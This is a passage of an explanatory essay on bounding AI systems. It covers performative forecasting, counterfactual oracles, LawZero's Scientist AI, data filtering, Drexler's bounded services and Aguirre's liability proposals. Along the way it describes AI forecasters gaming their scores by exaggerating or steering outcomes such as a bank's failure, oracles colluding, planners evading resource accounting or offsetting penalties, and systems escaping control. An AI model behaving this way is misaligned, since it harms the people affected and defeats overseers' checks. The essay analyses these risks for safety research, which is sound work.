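Of the three domains, forecasting has the weakest knowledge boundary. AlphaFold and the agents that translated Bun could do their tasks without information about most of the world, but a program that forecasts next year's bread prices can't. Bread prices depend on the weather at harvest time, whether a government bans grain exports, whether a new variety of wheat resists drought, and what bakers, traders and shoppers believe everyone else will do. Even Simon, who thought most industries were only loosely connected, made an exception for consumption.

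As with the hospital's helium, a price can stand in for much of this. A forecaster could copy the price in the wheat futures market, where traders agree today on a price for later delivery. But to beat the market, it has to notice something the traders have missed, such as a fungus, an election or a new kind of oven.

### A wide model with a narrow goal

Suppose the program forecasts that a loaf will cost £1.50 next year, and somebody seals the forecast in an envelope, opens it a year later and scores it by its squared error. The penalty is 0.01 whether the loaf costs £1.40 or £1.60, so the score doesn't favour cheap or expensive bread. The forecast also can't move the price, because nobody reads it until the year is over. Like the program that predicts missing words in existing books, this one may model people very well and still have no incentive to influence them.

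This depends on what else the program can do. If it could trade wheat, it could raise its score by pushing the price of bread towards its own forecast. A forecaster's goal boundary is strong because the score favours no particular outcome, but it must be paired with an action boundary.

A system can therefore model a wide domain without steering it widely. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base an approach to safety on this in *The Scientist AI*, an overview of work at the research organisation LawZero. They say an entity is an agent to the extent that it has available actions, goals and intelligence, and they hope to increase the intelligence while limiting the other two. They take as their example the laws of physics, which predict that an apple will fall without preferring that it miss the person asleep under the tree. The sealed forecast is a simple case where this works, but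 most forecasts are made for people to read.

### What happens when people read the forecast

Suppose a traffic service publishes the probability *p* of a jam on a bridge. If *p* is below one half, drivers take the bridge, and the probability of a jam is 0.9. Otherwise they go another way, and the probability is 0.1. So no forecast the service publishes can be accurate.

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that this difficulty disappears if people's response changes gradually with the forecast. Write *f*(*p*) for the probability of the event once people have read the forecast *p*. If *f* is continuous, there must be some *p* for which *f*(*p*) = *p*, and that forecast is accurate even though everybody has read it. For example, if the probability of a jam is 0.9 − 0.8*p*, a forecast of 0.5 is accurate.

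Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections in 1954. Voters may join the side that a forecast favours (a bandwagon effect) or sympathise with the side that is behind (an underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote without a published forecast, and loses half a point for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50. If a pollster publishes 52, the candidate gets 51, but if the pollster publishes 51.3, the candidate gets about 51.3. To find that number, the pollster needs to know how voters respond to polls as well as how they intend to vote.

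Robert Lucas raised a related problem for economic policy in 1976. Economists had estimated their models from past behaviour and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect, so a new policy can change the relationships the models rely on. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent minus half of any inflation that people didn't expect. If people expect 2 per cent inflation and get 6, unemployment falls to 3 per cent, and a government might conclude that it can reduce unemployment by raising inflation. But once people expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 per cent.

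The Lucas critique is about how people react to a policy, while Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon wrote about how people react to a forecast. In both cases, the forecaster needs a model of how people form their expectations, which further weakens the knowledge boundary.

### Stable forecasts and high-scoring forecasts

Machine learning researchers now call a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using it. For a single published probability and a suitable scoring rule, stability means that *f*(*p*) = *p*, as in the examples of the bridge and the election. A model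 is performatively optimal if it scores best when each model is judged on the data that results from using that model.

The two can differ. Suppose a company's sales have a 70 per cent chance of rising if the published forecast is neutral at 50 per cent, and each further point in the forecast raises the real chance by a fifth of a point, because it encourages customers. (This is a version of a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, with invented numbers.)

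| Published forecast | Real chance that sales rise | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The forecast with the best expected score is wrong by nearly seven points. It scores well because it makes the rise in sales more certain, and therefore easier to predict. A forecaster that maximises its score will therefore exaggerate, even though it has no stake in the company.

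Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not only squared error, there are situations in which the only accurate forecast doesn't get the best score. A strictly proper rule is one that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that make the error as small as they like if the forecast's influence is limited, but they prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, suggests another remedy for yes-or-no questions, in which users can audit forecasters and impose a penalty on those who fail.

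How developers train the forecaster matters as much as how they score it. If they train it on past data, publish its forecasts, and keep retraining it on the outcomes, the forecast for the company goes from 70 per cent to 74, then 74.8, and settles at 75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the world doesn't react too strongly to the forecasts. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of algorithms that learn as they go.

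A forecaster will reach 83.3 per cent only if it learns in training that changing the forecast changes the sales. Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that training on historical data gives a system no practice at this, because its predictions can't alter the past. Training that tries out different forecasts and reinforces whichever score best does. They warn that developers could also accidentally restore the incentive to steer, for example by choosing training methods by their total score. So two forecasters with the same scoring rule can differ in whether they steer.

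### Two accurate forecasts for one bank

A perfectly accurate forecaster may still have a choice of forecasts. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.05 if the published probability of failure is below 0.5. If the published probability is 0.5 or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95.

| Published forecast | Real chance of failure | Expected squared error |
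| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 are both exactly right and get the same score, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Whatever else determines which forecast is made also determines whether the bank will probably survive.

Which accurate forecast a system settles on might be an accident of training. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank run in which forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. With their formula, a forecaster that starts at 0.55 and keeps updating to match the latest probability drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.65 drifts up to 0.9. Treutlein and Hudson similarly say that the forecast a system settles on will depend on where it starts and how it searches. The bank could therefore fail because of the forecast even though nobody intended it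 and the forecaster had no goal concerning the bank.

With slightly different numbers, the score can also determine which forecast is published. If a low forecast leaves the bank with a 0.10 chance of failure instead of 0.05, the expected error of the low forecast rises to 0.09, while that of the high one stays at 0.0475. A forecaster that maximises its score would then publish 0.95 and make the bank's failure nearly certain, because a nearly certain failure is easier to predict than a fairly likely survival.

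Checking the forecaster's record wouldn't reveal this, because the bank's ruin would count as a correct prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that actively shape the data while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

These effects occur only if readers act on the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, call a platform's ability to steer people through its predictions "performative power". A forecaster with an excellent record may have a lot of this power, while an unknown website has very little. Improving a forecaster's accuracy can therefore also increase its influence.

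AI forecasters are getting close to the best human ones. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the leading language models on its ForecastBench test had overtaken the general public but still trailed superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. From the trend, it projected that the models would catch up around November 2026. This projection applies to questions with clear answers. It is also weak evidence about performative forecasts, since few people would change their plans because of an answer given in a test.

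### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to make the sealed envelope part of the training. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", which works as follows:

1. The oracle answers a question about the future.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" happens. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.
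3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's reward is *I* × *S*, where *S* is its accuracy score and *I* is 1 if its answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. It does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its reward is 0 whenever someone reads the answer.

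This suits warnings particularly well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. A regulator who asks about the bank wants to know what will happen if nobody steps in.

For other purposes, the answers can be systematically wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned its basic profit if nobody saw the prediction. If the prediction was published, the company earned 70 per cent of its basic profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict 6 for a company whose basic profit was 6, but publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. An accurate published prediction would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but never reached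 zero for published ones.

A forecaster with no incentive to cause harm can still cause it. Suppose rumours have given the bank a 0.6 chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. The counterfactual oracle truthfully reports 0.6. Depositors read the forecast and the chance rises to 0.95, so the effect boundary has failed even though the goal boundary has held.

The method also needs outcomes that an automatic system can check without being fooled. To learn whether a medical treatment works, people would have to test it even when they never saw the oracle's answer. They also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Critics add that several capable oracles might collude, with each one's answers helping the others.

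### Scientist AI

LawZero's Scientist AI relies on consequence-invariance, the rule that the downstream effects of a prediction must never serve as a training signal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for it. Developers first label each statement in the training data as something a source said, unless it is a direct measurement or has been proven. For example, "the bank is sound" becomes "the chairman said that the bank is sound". They then train a predictor to estimate the probability of any statement, given a fixed set of such data.

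Under consequence-invariance, developers must not reward a predictor because its forecasts led to good results, or choose between saved versions by how their forecasts turned out after release. Later events can enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations. The predictor can still learn how forecasts affect banks. It treats its own published answer as an intervention and estimates the probability of failure if the system were to publish 0.05, 0.95, or any other value.

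Bengio and colleagues assign the choice between the two accurate forecasts to the "scaffold", the ordinary software around the predictor, which must use explicit criteria that people have audited. One acceptable criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, which gives 0.05 for the bank. If no forecast is accurate, as with the bridge, the scaffold can pick a forecast with the smallest possible error. For the bridge, that is a forecast near 0.5, which is wrong by about 0.4.

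Fornasiere and colleagues suggested a tie-break that ignores consequences, such as picking the prediction that "commits the least about the future". If this means the least confident prediction, the rule can't choose between 0.05 and 0.95, which are equally confident. If the two accurate forecasts were 0.05 and 0.90, it would pick 0.90, and the bank would probably fail. Choosing by predicted harm seems better. This is steering, but the designers have moved the decision to where people can inspect it.

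Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their theorem bounds the probability at *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. For example, for a chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns with each of them. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

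They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors often share a cause, and a predictor that underestimated one kind of psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors at once. They also assume that *C* is small, on the grounds that training never rewards a predictor for its effects. The argument about coordination doesn't help with the bank, where a single published number is enough to cause harm. Safety there depends on the scaffold and on a "guardrail", which withholds an answer if the predictor expects releasing it to raise the risk of harm too much.

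### Making an agent out of a predictor

Critics reply that a predictor with no goals can still be the main part of an agent. Somebody who has bet on the bank's collapse could list 1,000 things to do or publish, ask the predictor for the probability of collapse after each, and carry out the one with the highest probability. A short program could repeat this every minute. The program and the predictor would together be a full planner, with the predictor as its world model and winning the bet as its goal. The critics think such a planner could also arise by accident, wherever a predictor's answers reliably lead to actions.

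LawZero's researchers accept much of this. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't prevent people from using the predictor in an agentic system, and they exclude deliberate misuse from their argument. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), describes using probabilistic predictions to design experiments, which means using predictions to choose actions. Fornasiere and colleagues say access will need restrictions, including a ban on asking what an expert would do in the user's position.

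The reply is a strong objection to the idea that a pure predictor is safe no matter who uses it, but a weaker objection to the claim that training matters. A system trained to raise a company's share price over several years has learned to get results in the world. A system trained to match fixed data hasn't had that practice, and somebody has to give it a goal. But if the predictor already models politics, markets and people, adding the goal may take only a few lines of code.

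## Boundaries that designers impose

Designers who don't want anyone to turn a predictor into a planner can try to keep the predictor free of knowledge about the outside world. They can also restrict what a system can do, narrow its goal, or penalise it for changing things outside its domain. Researchers have proposed all four methods, but most of the recent experiments are on limiting knowledge.

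### Training without the outside world

A reader commenting on the 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky suggested giving an AI little information beyond physics and chemistry. The AI could design microscopic machines, and people could check the designs in simulations and isolated laboratories. The reader thought such an AI wouldn't know enough about the world to take it over.

Yudkowsky argued in the debate that abilities are harder to separate than they look. Nobody could train a system to be very good at driving red cars and leave it unable to drive blue ones, because the two tasks need almost the same skills. He suspects that proving theorems and manipulating people also have more in common than most people realise. Even so, he said he expects the first workable safety method to consist "98%" of not thinking about dangerous topics that the task doesn't need. He doubts that designers can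 easily achieve this.

The most direct way to try to impose a boundary is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology with dangerous uses before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter first searched for words such as "pathogen". In one version, documents with at least two such words went to a small classifier, which separated dangerous biology from ordinary biology. This filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

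The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of a test of the knowledge they were missing, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated skills. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the forbidden subject, while safeguards that developers add after training often fail within a few hundred steps.

The boundary failed when somebody supplied the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading a short scientific abstract, and the filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Similarly, a laboratory planner trained without text about politics could use a news article about a strike as soon as a search returned one. Another technique, which scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject, made the supplied text less useful, but no combination of defences withstood both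 retraining and supplied text.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests whether filtering training data can remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens (words or parts of words), because a document about something else may contain a medical sentence. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to cutting the computation to about a thirtieth. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's score in biology but not in more distant subjects, and it became more effective as the models grew.

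The filtered model could still learn to recognise and refuse medical questions, and it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training. A planner might therefore be able to pass a question to a person even when it knows too little to answer it.

Small leaks can matter, though. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, therefore added a second defence to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For their largest model, with about a billion parameters, the results were:

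| | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added error on medical questions | 1.27 | 4.09 |
| Added error on biology questions | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Added error on other questions | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Medical text needed to undo it | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

The first three rows compare each model with an unfiltered one, and "undo" means matching the unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers. Suppression made this take about 20 times as much training, but that was still only about a ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion tokens the model had trained on. A boundary like this slows down someone who is trying to remove it, and it should hold much better when nobody is trying to.

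Medical text is also easier to remove from training data than text about people. Novels, news, laws and most web pages are about people, and a model trained on the remaining text might not understand its instructions. A model trained on measurements instead of prose, such as AlphaFold, avoids this problem but can do far fewer things.

Training only on narrow data may not produce even the narrow skill. In experiments on an artificial task, *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) finds that networks sometimes have to train on a wide range of data to learn a narrow skill within that range. This happens when difficult skills build on simpler ones, which networks learn from the wider data. Designers then can't restrict the training data as tightly, but the wider data needn't include data about people. For chemistry, the simpler skills might be arithmetic and geometry. Designers could instead train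 a general model and cut it down afterwards, but this is difficult because a skill often isn't confined to parts that they can remove.

### A planner with a crude model of people

A genie, in Yudkowsky's sense, is an AI that carries out the tasks it is given. His "behaviorist genie", described on Arbital, would understand material objects and technology. It would know that people exist but could represent their minds only crudely, with a restricted class of models. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who worked when it was unfashionable for scientists to discuss what went on inside people's heads.

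The restriction is meant to make it harder for the AI to manipulate its users. It should also prevent the AI from simulating people in so much detail that the simulations are sapient. Yudkowsky thinks a genie like this could still achieve some important technical feats, though its designers would have to solve most of the other safety problems too.

For example, the planner designing a water membrane could use the fact that inspectors approve 80 per cent of applications that include a certain test, but it couldn't represent what an inspector believes or fears. This restriction would make it worse at some honest work, such as writing a report that engineers won't misread.

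A crude model may also be enough to manipulate someone. If past applications with short sections on risk did better, the planner could shorten that section without knowing why inspectors prefer it short. The restriction works better against persuasion that depends on understanding a particular person than against tricks that simple statistics can reveal.

Nobody has a reliable way to enforce the restriction in a system that learns its own model of the world. A simpler version of the problem, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists separately, is how to build an AI that never learns, or wants to learn, one particular thing.

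### Services with a budget and a deadline

Drexler's proposal bounds an AI's actions and goals, so its knowledge can be broad. In his 2019 report, each AI service has objectives limited in space, time and scope, and it loses points for using resources and for causing effects unrelated to the task.

With scoring like this, stronger optimisation can make a planner use fewer resources. Suppose that each doubling of computing time adds 5 points to an enzyme design's score, and each hour used subtracts 0.1 points. Going from 25 to 50 hours adds 5 points and subtracts 2.5, while going from 100 to 200 hours adds 5 and subtracts 10. The net score peaks at about 72 hours, so a planner that used thousands of hours would score much worse than one that stopped near 72.

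This depends on the planner's score counting every resource it uses. The planner would have a reason to use a neighbouring laboratory's computers if those hours didn't count. The goal boundary therefore needs an action boundary to protect the record of resource use. Controls on actions can fail too, as they did in the July 2026 security test.

Drexler uses machine translation as an example of broad knowledge in a narrow role. Translating well can require knowledge of almost anything people write about, but the system only returns a translation. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but in a later update he wrote that language models had surprised him, because a single general technology now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. He added that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt a model with further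 training or just a prompt.

Most specialised AI products are now made by restricting a general-purpose model. A bank's assistant may be limited to discussing accounts and cards, but the underlying model has usually learned about chemistry, law and persuasion as well. The bank sets the boundary through how it uses the model, and a different prompt could put the same model to work on something else. AlphaFold can't be redirected like that because it learned only to predict molecular structures.

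In the update, Drexler also now thinks that language models significantly, though not decisively, undercut his original argument that a single general agent would be needlessly complicated to build. He still sees no compelling value in such agents but expects people to build them anyway. He observes that language models can readily play an AI with limited goals or one that plans to conquer the world, depending on the prompt.

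Limits on each service don't necessarily limit the whole collection. Drexler expects something like evolution to produce some tendency to gather resources, even if no single service has that goal. Suppose 100 companies offer design services, and the few whose services recommend buying more design work grow fastest. After some years those services might dominate the market, although each one still finishes its task and stops.

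Training can also limit how far into the future an AI's goal extends. MONA does this by ignoring later rewards, but the AI then misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good in advance.

### Penalising side effects

Designers could also try to limit effects directly. Arbital calls this the problem of "low impact". A common approach subtracts a penalty from the task score:

score = *U* − λ*D*(*w*, *w*₀),

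where *U* is the score for the task, *w* is the outside world after the planner acts, and *w*₀ is what the outside world would have been if the planner had done nothing. *D* measures the difference between the two, and λ sets how much that difference matters.

Suppose one plan for the membrane scores 90 and changes the outside world by 10 units, while another scores 95 and changes it by 40. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 85 and 75, so the planner chooses the first plan. With λ at 0.1, they are 89 and 91, so it chooses the second. If λ is high enough, the planner does nothing.

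One known failure is offsetting. Suppose a medical planner earns its score when a patient tests healthy. The patient would otherwise have died, so each additional year they live makes the world more different from *w*₀. After the test, the planner could reduce its penalty by letting the patient die. Comparing the world with its starting state instead of *w*₀ removes this comparison, but the planner would then be penalized for changes that other people make, so it would have a reason to stop them.

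The designers also have to choose *D*. Almost any action moves countless particles, so *D* must ignore most changes and count the ones people care about. It must also exempt the effects people want, since a drug that changed nothing outside the laboratory would be useless. Listing these exemptions is much like drawing the domain's boundary by hand.

A penalty can also conflict with a knowledge boundary, because the planner can avoid only the side effects that its model predicts. A planner trained only on chemistry might choose a cheap, effective solvent because its model doesn't include the neighbours who drink from the river beside the factory. To avoid harming them, it would need information about people that its designers had kept out of its training data. The designers could instead have someone else check the plan, which takes time but keeps that information out of the planner.

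### High ability in one domain

Mateusz's Bounded AI combines several of these limits. He conjectures that some combinations of AI abilities fall in a "Goldilocks Zone", where a system is capable enough to provide a significant share of the benefits of superintelligence but too weak in other respects to escape human control.

He wants designers to be able to interrupt a system when they aren't sure it is in the zone. Interruption works only if the harm becomes noticeable before it becomes unacceptable, so it is better suited to a planner that slowly contaminates cell cultures than to one that publishes a single damaging forecast.

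He also distinguishes a model's abilities from those of the whole system around it. Giving a model tools and a program that lets it act repeatedly can increase what the system can do, while monitoring can reduce it. Monitoring works only if the model can't get around it. A check by human chemists might be enough for a model that knows nothing about persuasion, but not for a more persuasive model with the same tools.

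Mateusz concedes that the proposal is much harder to apply in what he calls high-risk domains, where the abilities needed for great benefits are hard to separate from those sufficient for unacceptable damage. He says such domains are common, and his examples include medical research, psychotherapy, self-driving cars and software that lives depend on. He rules out automating AI safety research as a whole because people understand it too poorly to bound the effects, though he would allow automating parts of it that people can reliably check.

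This concession is large because it covers much of the work people most want AI to do. Designers could still give an AI the self-contained parts of that work, as in the cancer project. But somebody has to find those parts and connect them, and most of the difficulty may be in connecting them.

His evidence that abilities can be separated is mixed. AlphaFold supports the claim, but he also cited the unevenness of general models in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. That kind of unevenness was an accident of training, and he acknowledged that it might not last, so a designer can't rely on it.

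### Why users would pay for a wider scope

Competition may lead companies to remove even a boundary that works. The Gwern.net essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" argues that competition favours systems that act, and the same pressure favours widening the scope of a system that acts only within one domain. Suppose a bounded planner takes one day to design a membrane, and people spend nine days ordering materials and arranging tests. Doubling the planner's speed cuts the total from ten days to nine and a half. Letting the planner do half of the people's work, almost instantly, cuts it to five and a half. A company in a hurry would pay much more for the wider scope than for the faster designer.

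The company could end up with a general agent without ever deciding to build one. It could give the planner access to the suppliers' catalogue this month, the ordering system next month and an email account after that. Each step might save money and cause no visible harm.

One reply is that narrow systems are cheaper. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that the cost of running large models already pushes companies towards smaller, more specialised ones, and that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. The lower cost helps where the product is a prediction or a design, but it doesn't help the membrane company much, because its delays came from work outside the design.

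Another reply is that people might want general systems less if they had good bounded ones. Mateusz hopes that showing bounded systems to be useful would weaken the case for racing to build general ones. A commenter objected that persuading the leading companies wouldn't be enough, because many others would eventually be able to build dangerous systems. Mateusz answered that how people weigh the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are already in use, and that this might be possible to change, though he didn't claim it would be easy.

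### Closing off general systems by law

Aguirre wants governments to change the incentives by making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He thinks these systems pose the greatest danger. Under strict liability, developers would be responsible even if nobody could show they were at fault. All the companies involved would share this liability, and in some cases executives would be personally liable.

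Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that they can guarantee its safety. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it would face the usual regulation for cars. A company deciding whether to give its membrane planner an email account would have to weigh the days saved against the risk of becoming strictly liable.

Aguirre would also cap computation at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a system. No system had reached the training cap when he wrote in March 2025. He thinks the caps are practical because few companies make the specialised chips, and the chips can include hardware that enforces such limits. He expects an international agreement to work only after China and the United States have each decided independently that they don't want superintelligence.

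The caps would weaken as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems improved at the same rate, 10²⁷ operations would achieve after five years what had previously taken nearly 10²⁹. Governments would have to keep lowering the caps or rely on other rules.

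Aguirre thinks that human experts with good AI tools could achieve almost everything people want from general AI, but he acknowledges that the proposal would delay cures for diseases. Anyone who expects general systems to be safe will see that delay as a serious harm.

He also admits that the three properties are hard to separate, because pushing one very far tends to raise the others. It may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Self-driving is nominally a narrow task, but he notes that doing it reliably enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the real world. He suggests systems between the two extremes, for example by splitting computing power evenly between general training and training in one field. The resulting specialist would have nearly human general knowledge, so its knowledge boundary would be much weaker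 than AlphaFold's.

Under Aguirre's scheme, narrow AIs wouldn't always face lighter regulation. He thinks an AI with expertise in virology should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive, because people could use its answers to do great harm without the AI leaving its domain.
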